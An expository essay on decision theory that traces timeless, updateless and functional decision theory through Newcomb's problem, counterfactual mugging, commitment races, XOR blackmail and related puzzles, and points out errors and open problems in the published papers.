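Yudkowsky argues that an agent can test her decision theory on Newcomb's problem by trying the choice it rejects. A TDT agent who tries taking both boxes once will find an empty box, as she expected. A CDT agent who always takes both boxes and then tries taking one will find a million dollars where she expected nothing. Yudkowsky thinks this counts against CDT as a failed prediction counts against a theory in physics. He also gives a causal theorist's reply, that the right test is for an outside force the predictor didn't foresee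 to determine which boxes the agent gets. In that test, a person who gets both boxes always comes out $1,000 ahead. Each theory passes its own side's test, and the two sides disagree about which test is right because they disagree about what "if I took one box" means.

Martin Gardner offered a version of the problem in 1974 that seems to favour the causal theorist. Box B is transparent and contains a piece of paper with a large number on it. The agent wins the million if the number is prime, and the predictor chose a prime only if it expected her to take one box. Gardner remarked that nobody can turn a composite number into a prime by an act of will. Yudkowsky agrees, but adds that nobody can change her own decision either, because her decision computation has always had only one result. He prefers to say that she *determines* the result, and through it the number in the box, without changing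 anything. He calls this a timeless view of choice.

It follows that every option but one is logically impossible, just as it is impossible for 678 times 987 to equal 669,168. The agent can still consider the options because she doesn't yet know which one is possible. Yudkowsky objects that Bob imagines a world he can see is impossible, in which Andy and his exact copy run the same computation and get different answers.

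### Smoking and the twin

The new node makes no difference to the smoking case. In Yudkowsky's chewing-gum version, a gene makes people prone to throat abscesses and also makes them chew gum, which in fact protects against abscesses:

| | Die if they chew gum | Die if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| People with the gene | 89% | 99% |
| People without the gene | 8% | 11% |

To explain how a gene could affect what people decide even after they have read the research, Yudkowsky supposes that it affects which decision procedure they have. People without the gene are EDT agents, who avoid gum because chewing it would be bad news. People with the gene use some other procedure, which tells them to chew. Someone called Louie doesn't know which group he is in.

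In Louie's graph, an arrow runs from the gene to his choice, because the gene determines which procedure he uses. No arrow runs from the result of either procedure back to the gene. Setting the result to "chew" therefore doesn't change his chance of having the gene, but it lowers his risk of dying by ten percentage points if he has the gene and three if he doesn't, so he chews. For the same reason, a TDT agent smokes in the lesion problem. Newcomb's predictor copies the agent, simulates her or forecasts what she will do, but a lesion does none of these. This difference gives Yudkowsky a precise way to deny Gibbard and Harper's claim that the two problems have the same structure.

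Cooperation with a twin works like the calculator example. If the agent and her twin are running the same computation, setting its result to "cooperate" makes both of them cooperate, and each gets $1,000,000. Setting it to "defect" gives each of them $1,000. The agent doesn't consider the two outcomes in which only one of them cooperates. This reasoning helps only to the extent that the other player is running the same computation. Two people who merely went to the same school are a much harder case, and the manuscript has no method for deciding how alike two different computations are.

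### Counterfactual mugging

According to Yudkowsky, an agent using TDT also pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker problem. The driver's prediction of whether the hitchhiker will pay depends on the same computation that later decides what she does at the cash machine. If she supposes that this computation outputs "don't pay", her causal graph implies that the driver leaves her in the desert. So she pays, even though she is already in the city.

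This works because her rescue depends on her decision computation. In March 2009, Vladimir Nesov had published a problem on LessWrong, *Counterfactual Mugging*, in which the agent learns something that doesn't depend on that computation. An honest predictor called Omega tells the agent that it has just tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay the $100 on tails.

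Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. If she had known about the game in advance, she could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 should she ever refuse. But she first hears of it when the coin has already landed, and from then on paying can only cost her $100. Nesov closes off the easy ways out. Omega will never come back, so paying won't earn her a reputation. And if there are many parallel worlds, the coin landed tails in nearly all of them, so she can't tell herself that another version of her is collecting the money.

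A TDT agent starts from what she knows, including that the coin landed tails. Her graph has an arrow from her decision computation to Omega's forecast, so setting the computation's result to "pay" changes what Omega would have done on heads. But she gives heads a probability of zero, and nothing she sets in the graph alters that. She therefore values paying at −$100 and refusing at $0.

Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong answer. In July 2009 he wrote that an agent who expected many such offers would rewrite herself to accept them, so the right answer should be to accept, but that he had no general theory that gave this answer. He wanted to decide as if he didn't know how the coin had landed, then carry out that decision even though he did know, but he had no good formal way to express this. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* page, CDT and EDT both refuse, and TDT's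 answer is undefined. The page adds that even a CDT agent would have a reason to pay if Omega came back repeatedly.

Some LessWrong readers tried to justify paying without requiring the agent to ignore anything she has learned. Omega may have made its forecast by simulating her, and the simulated agent would also have seen a coin land tails. She then can't tell whether she is the original or the simulation, and if she is the simulation, paying earns the original $10,000. This is a good reason to pay an Omega that simulates her, but the argument fails if Omega predicts her choice without simulating anyone, as a predictor can.

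Others looked for everyday cases. One reader described a lottery company that sells tickets for $100 with a prize of $10,000. Only two tickets are left when the sellers come to your door. You're out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you with his own money, and it loses. The ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it, and most people would pay him back. But you also have to go on living next door to Bob, and you want him to do you favours in future. Those motives may be the main reasons people would pay, and Nesov's problem leaves out both.

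At first sight, a symmetrical version of the problem seems to me stronger evidence for paying than either of these. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, and then hands over $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other result. Someone who always pays makes $9,900 every time, and someone who always refuses makes nothing, so paying doesn't require accepting a loss for the sake of a world that didn't happen. But an agent who knows she will decide the same way on heads and on tails can see that paying now also determines what Omega predicts she would do on the other result, so she can pay without ignoring how the coin landed. If Omega asks for $200 on tails and $100 on heads, she can't assume that she would decide the same way, and the original difficulty returns.

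*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game with the same structure but no superhuman predictor. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability, p, that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. (Bob's payoffs reward an honest estimate.) If Alice draws a low card and shows it, she loses nothing. But Bob knows how she thinks. If she is someone who shows low cards, he can tell that any card she hides is high, so she loses a dollar whenever she draws a high card, and her expected loss is 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob can only say 50%, and she loses 25 cents every time.

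Alice can keep a secret only if she is also willing to stay silent when she has nothing to hide. People sometimes do this, for instance by refusing on principle to answer a question when the honest answer would do them no harm. If Alice decides only after looking at her card, and considers only what happens from then on, she will always show a low card.

### Dai's procedure

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (August 2009), Wei Dai proposed a theory that handles these cases. It drew on ideas from the LessWrong discussions, including Nesov's, and readers came to call it updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai describes the problem from the position of an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has its own source code, S, and an input, X, which contains all its memories and sensor data. It must choose an output, Y.

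Dai first considers what follows if S returns one output rather than another on input X. Any program that calls S with input X will receive that output and continue accordingly. The output also affects programs that call different code, if that code always returns the same answers as S or answers that depend on those of S in some regular way. To apply this to the physical world, Dai treats the whole universe as a program that calls S.

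The AI doesn't know which program the universe is, so it has a list of candidates, and a utility function that scores the ways in which they might run. Given X, it does the following:

1. It goes through the candidate programs and looks for places where they call S with input X, or do something that depends on what S returns there.
2. For each possible output Y, it estimates how all the programs would run if S returned Y on X.
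3. It scores these runs, weights each score by its probability, and returns the Y with the highest total.

Dai leaves the second step to what he calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine", a stand-in for a theory of mathematical uncertainty that nobody had. Later versions of UDT replaced the subroutine with a search for proofs. He names a second unsolved problem, how to translate what people care about into preferences over programs.

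The algorithm never uses X to rule out a candidate program and raise the probabilities of the others. If nothing in a program depends on what S returns for X, the program runs the same way whatever Y is, so it doesn't affect the comparison and its probability needn't be set to zero. A program that does depend on the answer keeps its original weight, even if X shows that the AI isn't in it.

Dai wrote out counterfactual mugging as a short program of this kind. (In his version Omega asks for the money on heads, but I keep Nesov's.) The AI starts with $100. If it returns "pay" on seeing tails, it ends with $0 after tails and $10,100 after heads, an average of $5,050. If it returns "refuse", it ends with $100 either way. The tails input only tells the AI which of its outputs it is choosing. The heads run still counts in the average, so the AI pays and is better off by an average of $4,950, the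 same figure Nesov gives. With these sums, paying has the higher average as long as Omega's forecasts are right more than 50.5% of the time.

Dai uses an example to show that an agent who never updates can still learn. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the AI must state its probability that the next ball is red, and it gets a score that rewards accuracy. It chooses what to say after each possible history of draws to maximize its average score over all the orders in which the balls could come out. The best answer is the proportion of red balls left in the urn, which is a half at the start and four ninths if the first ball was red. An ordinary Bayesian would give the same numbers. A UDT agent can respond freely to evidence because its policy can specify a different action for each input, but the evidence doesn't change the standard by which it judges the whole policy.

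Soares and Fallenstein use this to argue for the theory. An agent who chooses whole policies can always choose to act as an updating agent would, so she never does worse than an updating agent. She sometimes does better, because an updating agent can't always do what the best policy requires. In their case of the criminal with the virus, a policy of paying brings on the attack and costs $100 million, while a policy of refusing costs nothing. The argument is correct as long as both agents are measured before anything has happened. But it gives no reason why someone who has already seen a coin land tails should still measure that way.

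### Two copies and two labels

In 2010 Dai found a flaw in his own procedure. In his example, two copies of an agent are in separate rooms. One sees the label 1 and the other sees the label 2, and each must press button A or button B. They win a prize only if they press different buttons.

The first copy runs S on the input "1" and asks whether A or B would be the better output. That depends on what S returns on the input "2", which is a separate computation. Nothing in the situation favours either button, so she breaks the tie with a simple rule, such as choosing the letter that comes first in the alphabet. The other copy does the same in the other room, so they both press A and win nothing.

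Dai's repair appeared under the title *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*, and readers know the new version as UDT1.1. Before looking at its input, the algorithm lists every policy, works out the expected utility of each and selects the best. Only then does it look at its input and do what the policy prescribes. With two labels and two buttons there are four policies:

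| Policy | Result |
|---|---|
| A on label 1, A on label 2 | No prize |
| A on label 1, B on label 2 | Prize |
| B on label 1, A on label 2 | Prize |
| B on label 1, B on label 2 | No prize |

The two policies in the middle are also tied, but this tie does no harm. Both copies go through the same list and break the tie in the same way, so they choose the same policy. Each then checks her label, and they press different buttons.

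At least one reader objected that the original version could also win if its mathematical intuition happened to imply that S returns B on "2" whenever it returns A on "1". This is true, but the solution would then depend entirely on the mathematical intuition, which Dai hadn't explained, whereas UDT1.1 gets the answer from its own procedure.

Comparing whole policies requires a very large search. An agent with only ten bits of memory has 1,024 possible inputs, so with two acts to choose from she must compare 2 to the power of 1,024 policies, a number with 309 digits. Dai had warned that he described his first version as a brute-force search only because that was simple, and that a real system would need something cleverer.

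For policy selection to make an agent pay Omega, she has to evaluate her policies with the probabilities she had before she saw the coin. If she has seen tails and uses what she now knows, a policy of paying on tails is worth −$100, and she refuses as before. This is why *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) prefers the word "updatelessness" to "policy selection". The same paper separates updatelessness from the other idea behind these theories, that an agent's choice settles what her copies and predictors do. A twin prisoner's dilemma calls only for the second idea, because neither player observes anything before choosing.

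### Whose probabilities?

The $4,950 depends on giving heads and tails an even chance, and soon after Nesov's post people began to ask where those odds came from. The July 2009 post *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* raises the question for readers already willing to pay. The agent in the story never gave the coin a 50% chance of landing heads, because she first heard about it when Omega told her it had landed tails. Nesov even lets the coin be deterministic, so someone with enough information about the toss could have known the result in advance. The 50% belongs to a hypothetical earlier self who knew about the game but not the result of the toss.

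*Embedded Agency* describes UDT as doing whatever one's earlier self would have committed to, but an agent has many earlier selves, who would have committed to different things. LessWrong readers showed how much this can matter by inventing No-mega, who never asks anyone for anything and gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay Omega. If a box contains No-mega with probability p and Omega with its coin otherwise, a policy of paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000. An agent who sets her policy before opening the box should therefore pay Omega only if p is below about 33%.

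A UDT agent can't argue that meeting No-mega is now very unlikely because Omega has appeared, since that would be updating on Omega's appearance. To justify paying the $100, she has to hold that No-mega was always improbable compared with Omega, or that an opposite being, who rewards people for paying, was just as likely as No-mega and cancels out its effect. Either may be true, but it is strange for her decision to depend on this. An agent who initially considered No-mega more probable should refuse to pay.

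The difficulty is greater if Omega uses arithmetic instead of a coin. Suppose it asks for $100 if 678 times 987 is 669,186, and otherwise pays $10,000 to anyone it predicts would have handed over the $100. Before doing the multiplication, the engineer with the two calculators would gladly have agreed to this. Afterwards she knows that no other answer was possible. If she should ignore the coin she has seen, it isn't clear why she shouldn't also ignore the multiplication, and then it is hard to say how much mathematics she should ignore. She can't ignore all of it, because she needs some to work out which policy is best. Dai's 2009 procedure doesn't settle this, because it leaves all such questions to the mathematical intuition.

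Within days, Dai raised doubts about his proposal in the comments under it. He imagined two people who each design an AI. The AIs will face Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, then play one round of the prisoner's dilemma against each other without seeing each other's code. Dai didn't think it would be irrational for the two people themselves to defect in a game like this. If it isn't, he reasoned, they should build AIs that defect too, even if that means adding an exception to an updateless algorithm that would otherwise cooperate.

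Dai disliked exceptions, so he tried out another rule, that the AI should do what its creator would want. For each input, it should return whatever its creator would have written in a giant table, given unlimited time. An AI with this rule pays Omega, because its creator would have wanted that before the coin was tossed. It also defects in the final game if its creator would have defected. Another reader suggested calling this "pass the buck" decision theory, which is partly fair, because the creator still needs a way to decide. Dai couldn't say how the rule was related to his own theory. But if an AI should judge its policies from some point in the past, one candidate is the moment when someone wrote its code. The AI would then have its makers' aims, but it would also judge its policies without any information they lacked.

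### Who commits first?

In a problem with a coin or an urn, the rest of the world responds to the agent's choice of policy only through a fixed rule, but another agent who is also choosing a policy might respond in any number of ways.

A comment under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* gives an example in which TDT seems to lose. Omega has some TDT programs and invites a player to submit one more. The programs then play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in pairs. If both programs in a pair cooperate, each gets 5, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets 0. Omega's programs have access to the player's submission, but each has only a 50% chance of facing it.

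If the player submits a CDT program, each TDT program calculates that cooperating will get it 5 against another TDT program and 0 against the CDT program, for an average of 2.5. Defecting would get it only 1, because the other TDT program would defect too. Each TDT program therefore cooperates, and the CDT program defects against it and gets 6. If the player submits a TDT program instead, all the programs cooperate and the player's program gets 5. So even a player who believes in TDT would do better to submit a CDT program.

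Yudkowsky first answered that he had claimed success only for problems in which the other party responds to what the agent decides, whereas Omega's programs respond to how the agent's decision depends on theirs. He also answered that Omega's programs might adopt a policy of defecting whenever someone submits a CDT program, which would give the player a reason to submit TDT instead. The programs would do worse by defecting if the player had submitted CDT anyway, but if the policy worked, no player would submit CDT.

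But the player can do the same. She could submit a CDT program no matter what the others threaten, and then the threat hurts only those who made it. Each side wants the other to take its policy as given. Yudkowsky called this the question of "who acts first" in timeless negotiations and listed it as an open problem. By 2019 writers on LessWrong were calling it the commitment races problem.

In Chicken, the simplest case, two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses face. A driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window wins, provided the other driver still has his. Ordinary drivers have to act faster to commit first. UDT agents don't, because each can follow the policy she would have committed to before she learned anything about the other. If she sees him throw out his steering wheel, she can still drive straight on, reasoning that a policy of never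 yielding would have discouraged him from throwing it out. He can reason the same way about her. If each expected the other to give in, never yielding looked best to both beforehand, and they crash.

In the virus case, a program loses nothing by refusing to pay if the criminal attacks only programs that he expects to pay. But he could also adopt a policy of attacking every program that refuses, and hope that the programs take this into account when they choose. Whether refusal is still the best policy depends on which of them treats the other's policy as fixed, and neither TDT nor UDT has a rule for deciding this. An agent who thinks hard about her opponent before choosing might discover that he has already committed himself and conclude that she should give way. It is alarming that a theory of rational choice would thus give agents a reason to commit before thinking very hard.

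In 2009, Yudkowsky suspected that agents in a small group who reason alike, but differently from everyone else, might be able to defect and get away with it. But he added that if all small groups thought so, they would together form one large group that reasons alike, and the advantage would vanish. He also doubted that anyone could escape from a large group by adding randomness to their decisions, since the others would have the same idea for the same reason. He wrote that his understanding of this was still shaky and that he wouldn't try much of it in real life.

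## What does functional decision theory recommend, and how does it calculate?

A TDT agent has a graph with a node for her own computation, but she still updates on what she sees, so she won't pay in counterfactual mugging. A UDT agent pays, but Dai's procedure leaves its hardest step to a subroutine that nobody had written. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in 2017, uses TDT's graph and, like UDT, does not update on observations. In a conference paper of the same year, Soares and Levinstein call FDT a successor to TDT and a generalisation of UDT, and say it came largely out of unpublished discussions among several people.

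### Subjunctive dependence

When an agent imagines acting differently, she has to choose which other facts to change along with her act. A CDT agent changes only what the act would cause, while an FDT agent changes everything that subjunctively depends on her decision. Two physical systems are subjunctively dependent when they behave alike because both compute, or model, the same function.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two distant calculators, much like Yudkowsky's earlier pair, that are both adding 6288 and 1048. If one shows 7336, the other almost certainly does too. An occasional error, for instance from a cosmic ray hitting a circuit, only weakens the connection.

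The calculators would match even without a common cause. Any two calculators on Earth owe their existence to many of the same historical events, but if aliens on the far side of the universe had discovered arithmetic for themselves, their calculators would show 7336 too.

Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever her calculator displays, her note depends on the calculator causally. It also depends on it subjunctively, because she would have written something else if the display had been different. Correlation alone is not subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the Tokyo calculator would still have been pink if the scribe had bought a green one.

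A predictor who models an agent's reasoning, whether mentally, on paper or with a computer simulation, is like the second calculator. The smoking lesion doesn't model the agent's reasoning, so whether she has it doesn't subjunctively depend on her decision, however strongly the lesion and smoking are correlated.

Knowing that a predictor is right 99% of the time isn't enough to tell an FDT agent what to do in Newcomb's problem. She also has to know, or assume, something about how it makes its predictions. Suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and that the predictor goes only by eye colour. In a later version of their paper, Soares and Levinstein hold that a blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this should take both boxes, because the prediction doesn't depend on how she decides.

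### The rule

Yudkowsky and Soares state FDT as a formula:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The symbols have these meanings:

- P is the agent's probability distribution. It covers ordinary facts and also the outputs of mathematical functions, such as the value of 6288 + 1048.
- G is a graph whose arrows show what depends on what, including dependence that isn't causal.
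- x is what the agent has observed.
- a is one of the acts open to her.
- V is the utility of the outcome, and E(V | …) is its expected value under the supposition after the bar.
- do(…) is Pearl's operation of setting a node and recalculating everything downstream of it.
- "argmax over a" means the act for which the expected value is highest.

FDT(P, G, x) appears twice, with two meanings. On the left it is the act the procedure returns. Inside the brackets it names a node in the agent's graph that stands for whatever the procedure returns. The agent can have this node without knowing its value, just as the engineer had a node for 678 times 987 before she knew the product. A theorem Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 shows how to build a program that refers to itself in this way.

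The CDT rule in the same notation is:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

An FDT agent sets the node for the output of her decision procedure, whereas a CDT agent sets the node for her physical act.

FDT also differs from CDT in how the agent uses an observation. A CDT agent adds "Obs = x" to her suppositions, so she updates her probabilities on what she has seen. An FDT agent leaves P unchanged and uses the observation to choose which node to set, so she sets FDT(P, G, x) if she sees x and FDT(P, G, y) if she sees y. This is Dai's idea in graph form, and it changes the answer in counterfactual mugging. An FDT agent who has seen tails sets the node for what she does on tails, but heads keeps its probability of a half. Paying therefore has an expected value of $4,950 and refusing has an expected value of $0, so she pays. But she also needs to know whose earlier probabilities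 P should contain, a question that troubled readers of Dai's theory.

Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred to do without the graph G and give the agent only P and an operation for supposing that any given mathematical statement is true, such as "this procedure returns 'one box'". Nobody knows how to define that operation, so they assume the agent is given the graph, just as a CDT agent is given its causal graph. How to find the right graph is a separate and harder question.

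Once the graph is in place, FDT has much in common with the older theories. All three give the same advice whenever every correlation between the agent's act and the rest of the world comes from the act's own effects, as in the student's exam example. FDT is also compatible with Joyce's 1999 theorem in defence of CDT. It shows that an agent whose preferences and beliefs satisfy certain axioms maximises expected utility relative to some way of supposing that she performs each act. Joyce left open which way of supposing is right, so functional decision theorists can use his theorem too.

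The formula's node is named after FDT itself, which looks arbitrary. It means the agent has to be certain that she follows FDT, and stay certain of it in every scenario she imagines. Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain why they assume this. In the later version of the paper, Soares and Levinstein start with a more general node, "MyAlgorithm", which could stand for any procedure, and narrow it to FDT only to give definite examples. The general node seems better, since few people could be sure that they follow any decision theory exactly.

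### Newcomb's problem

Yudkowsky and Soares call their FDT agent Fiona. In her graph for Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the node for her decision procedure to her act and to the predictor's forecast, and the forecast determines what is in box B. She sets the node to each value in turn:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

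Fiona takes one box. Her figures match the EDT agent's, but the EDT agent gets them by treating her own act as evidence, so her answer depends on what she already expects to do. If the EDT agent were certain that she would take both boxes, she couldn't condition on taking one, so she would take both. Fiona can set her node to "one box" however sure she is that she'll do something else.

Fiona can follow her own reasoning, so she knows that she'll take one box and is 99% confident that box B is full. An obvious objection is that she should then take both. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that what she imagines when comparing options can differ from what she believes. For her to take both boxes, her procedure would have to return "both boxes", and the predictor has modelled that procedure. So when she considers taking both, she imagines a world in which box B is probably empty, though she believes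 that it is probably full. They compare this with a mathematician saying that elliptic curves would have different properties if Fermat's last theorem were false. Fiona doesn't think that a signal travels back in time from her choice to the box.

A causal theorist will say that Fiona is imagining the wrong world, because choosing both boxes won't change what is in them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the causal theorist asks her to imagine a different act while the output of her decision procedure stays the same, which they compare to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 although the sum is still 7336. They concede that both sides imagine impossible things. A CDT agent imagines that a reliable predictor fails just this once, or even that a perfect one is wrong. Fiona imagines that a fixed function returns something it doesn't return. They claim only that agents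 who imagine Fiona's kind of impossibility end up richer.

They also define a version of dominance that suits FDT, in which one act dominates another if switching to it never does worse and sometimes does better while the relevant subjunctive dependencies are held fixed. Taking both boxes doesn't dominate in this sense, because the forecast changes with the choice. But they accept that one can define dominance to suit any of the theories, including EDT, so this version is no more an independent argument for FDT than the usual one is for CDT.

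### The smoking lesion

To apply the formula to smoking, Yudkowsky and Soares have to specify what the lesion does, and they suppose that it changes what the agent wants. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her if she has the lesion and −$1 if she doesn't. The decision procedure therefore runs on different values in people with and without the lesion. These are two different computations, so each gets its own node. The lesion determines which one controls the agent's body, and Fiona can't tell which one she is running.

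Suppose that she does have the lesion. Let p be the probability she gives to having it, and q the probability she gives to smoking being the output of the other computation. When she sets the node for her own computation, the two options come to:

- Smoke: p × $11,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)
- Refrain: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

The $10,000 is the value of a 1% chance of surviving with the lesion, and the $990,000 is the value of a 99% chance of surviving without it. The second half of each line is the same because, if she lacks the lesion, the other computation decides whether she smokes. Smoking is therefore better by p × $1,000. If she thinks she has a 50% chance of having the lesion, smoking is better by $500, so she smokes.

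The value of q doesn't affect the comparison, but its correct value is zero, because someone who gets −$1 from smoking won't smoke. So only people with the lesion smoke, and when Fiona sees herself light a cigarette, she should conclude that she has the lesion and will almost certainly die of it. She doesn't count this bad news as a reason against smoking, because her graph has no arrow from her decision to the lesion.

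A TDT agent also smokes, but Yudkowsky's 2010 version of the problem used a different mechanism, a gene that affects which decision procedure people have. Neither version is very natural, and Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem "badly confused".

### Two full boxes

FDT's second difference from CDT did not affect the choice in those two problems, because the agent observed nothing before choosing. It matters in Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, where both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in box B only if she predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 if both boxes are full. The agent sees that both are full. CDT and EDT agents would take both boxes in this situation, so they nearly always find box B empty.

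Fiona's graph has one node for what her procedure returns on seeing a full box and another for what it returns on seeing an empty one. The forecast depends on the node for the full box. It also determines which of the two nodes will control what she does, because it determines what she sees. Having seen a full box, she sets the node for the full box, but she doesn't update P, so the box could still have been empty as far as the calculation goes. Let q now be the probability that she takes both boxes on seeing box B empty:

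- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

(The paper misprints $10,010 as "$110,00".) If box B is empty, she might as well take the $1,000, so q is 1, and the totals are $990,010 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. She therefore takes only box B when it is full, leaving behind $1,000 that she can see.

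The calculation works only if she ignores her observation that the box is full. At one point, Yudkowsky and Soares give an expression for her expected utility that also conditions on the box being full. This must be a slip, because with that condition she would get $1,001,000 from taking both boxes and $1,000,000 from taking one, so she would take both, as the CDT agent does.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Fiona's choice is the same as paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker problem. The driver and the predictor each provide something worth $1,000,000 only if they predict that the agent will give up $1,000 once she can see that she has the larger benefit. The cases are very similar, although a refuser gets $1,000 from the boxes and nothing in the desert, a difference that doesn't affect which choice is better. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people judge the cases differently because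 one story draws attention to the money on the table and the other to a death in the desert. They conclude that intuitions that depend so much on how the story is told don't deserve much trust. That is fair, but it also applies to the intuition in favour of paying the driver, which they had used to support their own view.

Unlike the EDT agent, Fiona wouldn't pay for a blindfold. What she learns never changes the probabilities she uses to judge a choice, so she doesn't expect information to make her worse off.

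Schwarz considers FDT's advice insane in this problem, in the twin prisoner's dilemma and in cases of blackmail. About blackmail he writes that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table", and one can say the same of the empty box when the agent is looking at a million dollars. The objection is serious, and it depends on whether an agent can rationally take an option she knows is worse.

### A letter about termites

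Soares and Fallenstein devised a problem in which EDT goes wrong even without uncertainty about desires. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor known for honesty and greed finds out whether the rumour is true. He also forecasts what she would do if he sent her a letter asking for $1,000. In the letter he explains that he has sent it only because exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't pay. Philosophers call this XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or". We assume that his forecasts are perfect and that the letter arrives.

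An EDT agent pays because, given the letter, paying would mean that she has no termites and loses only $1,000, while refusing would mean that she has them and loses $1,000,000. But paying doesn't change her chance of having termites. If that chance is 1%, someone who always pays loses $1,000,000 in 1% of cases and $1,000 in the rest, an average of $10,990. Someone who always refuses loses $10,000 on average. All the payer gets for her money is letters that arrive when the house is sound rather than when it is infested.

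The tickle defence doesn't help here. Even if a homeowner understands her own desires perfectly, she still finds that paying is correlated with having no termites, because the letter guarantees it. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the only way to stop her from paying is to make her certain that she won't, so that she can't even consider it. They take this as evidence that EDT agents respect too many correlations. But the fault may instead lie in choosing after updating. Before any letter comes, learning that she would pay if she received one is no evidence about termites, so an EDT agent who chose a policy at that point would refuse to pay. The case may therefore support Dai's idea more than it supports the graph.

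CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay, but for different reasons. In the CDT agent's graph, the termites are upstream of her act, so paying costs $1,000 without changing their probability. She would say that if she had paid, she would still have received the letter and had termites, and would have been $1,000 poorer. But then the letter would have been false, and a perfect predictor would have made a mistake. Fiona, the FDT agent, would say that if her procedure returned "pay", the predictor would have foreseen it and wouldn't have written to a house with termites. In her graph, the decision affects the circumstances in which letters arrive but has no effect on termites. If t is the chance of termites, paying costs her an extra (1 − t) × $1,000 on average.

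Soares and Levinstein calculate an extra cost of $1,000 for the same case, whatever the value of t, because they charge the payer even when no letter comes. This mistake doesn't affect the verdict.

Yudkowsky and Soares add a simpler case to show how EDT agents can keep making a bad choice because they expect to make it. An agent may take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, in which case she needs a $1,000 check-up. If an EDT agent believes that she almost always takes the $1, then taking the $100 would be evidence that a ray has hit her, so she takes the $1. By acting on her belief, she keeps it true. A CDT or FDT agent takes the $100.

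### The later paper

Soares and Levinstein published a revised version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 2020. They defend the same theory as Yudkowsky and Soares but argue for it differently. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on wealth, and are willing to defend leaving $1,000 in a transparent box on the grounds that agents who would do so are rich. Soares and Levinstein prefer cases where they expect everyone to agree on the right answer, such as the random coin and Mount Olympus. They say intuitions about Newcomb's problem are too divided to settle the matter. They also replace the smoking lesion with the termite letter, for the reasons that had made the lesion an embarrassment.

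Their formula is a sum over the states of the world s:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | do(FDT(P, G) = a)) × U(a, s)

This formula omits the observation x, which they count among the procedure's inputs, so a reader who met FDT only through it could easily overlook that the agent does not update on x. Unlike the 2017 formula, theirs allows that an agent may be unsure which graph is correct. She calculates the sum for each candidate graph and averages the results, weighted by how probable she thinks each graph is.

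The later version is also less definite about how a predictor works. In the conference version, Death runs a copy, or nearly a copy, of the agent's decision procedure. In the later one, he may look up her name in an appointment book. If she thinks the book is reliable, she should treat its entries as depending on her procedure, no matter who wrote them or how. This makes the theory easier to apply, but it makes it harder to distinguish Death's book from the predictor who goes by eye colour.

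Two more of Soares and Levinstein's cases show how much FDT's recommendation can depend on the choice of graph. In one, which comes from the philosopher Andy Egan, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She thinks the world would be better without them, but she is confident that only a psychopath would press it, and she would much rather live among psychopaths than die. Soares and Levinstein suppose that being a psychopath means being disposed to act in certain ways, and that the agent's decision procedure determines those dispositions. The graph then has an arrow from her procedure to whether she is a psychopath. If the procedure returned "press", she would be a psychopath and would die, so she doesn't press. A CDT agent who revises her beliefs as Joyce recommends probably won't press either, but that is because she becomes steadily more worried about what her own inclination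 reveals.

The other case is Murder Lesion, which Joyce discussed in 2012 and Soares and Levinstein describe as an alleged counterexample to FDT. An agent is aiming a gun at a despot. If she hits him, her country gains 10 units of utility. If she misses, he takes revenge and the country loses 30. If she doesn't shoot, nothing changes. One person in five has a lesion that gives them the nerve to shoot but also makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit. A CDT agent who deliberates as Joyce recommends ends up 25% sure that she has the lesion, which makes her indifferent between shooting and not shooting.

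Soares and Levinstein point out that the FDT procedure is a fixed mathematical function, so a lesion can change whether the agent does what the function returns, but not what it returns for given inputs. In the version they work through, a fraction y of people shoot or hold fire automatically, and the lesion affects which they do. Everyone else follows FDT, and one in five of them still has the lesion, so for them shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2 on average. Averaged over everyone, the output "shoot" adds 2 × (1 − y), so an FDT agent shoots.

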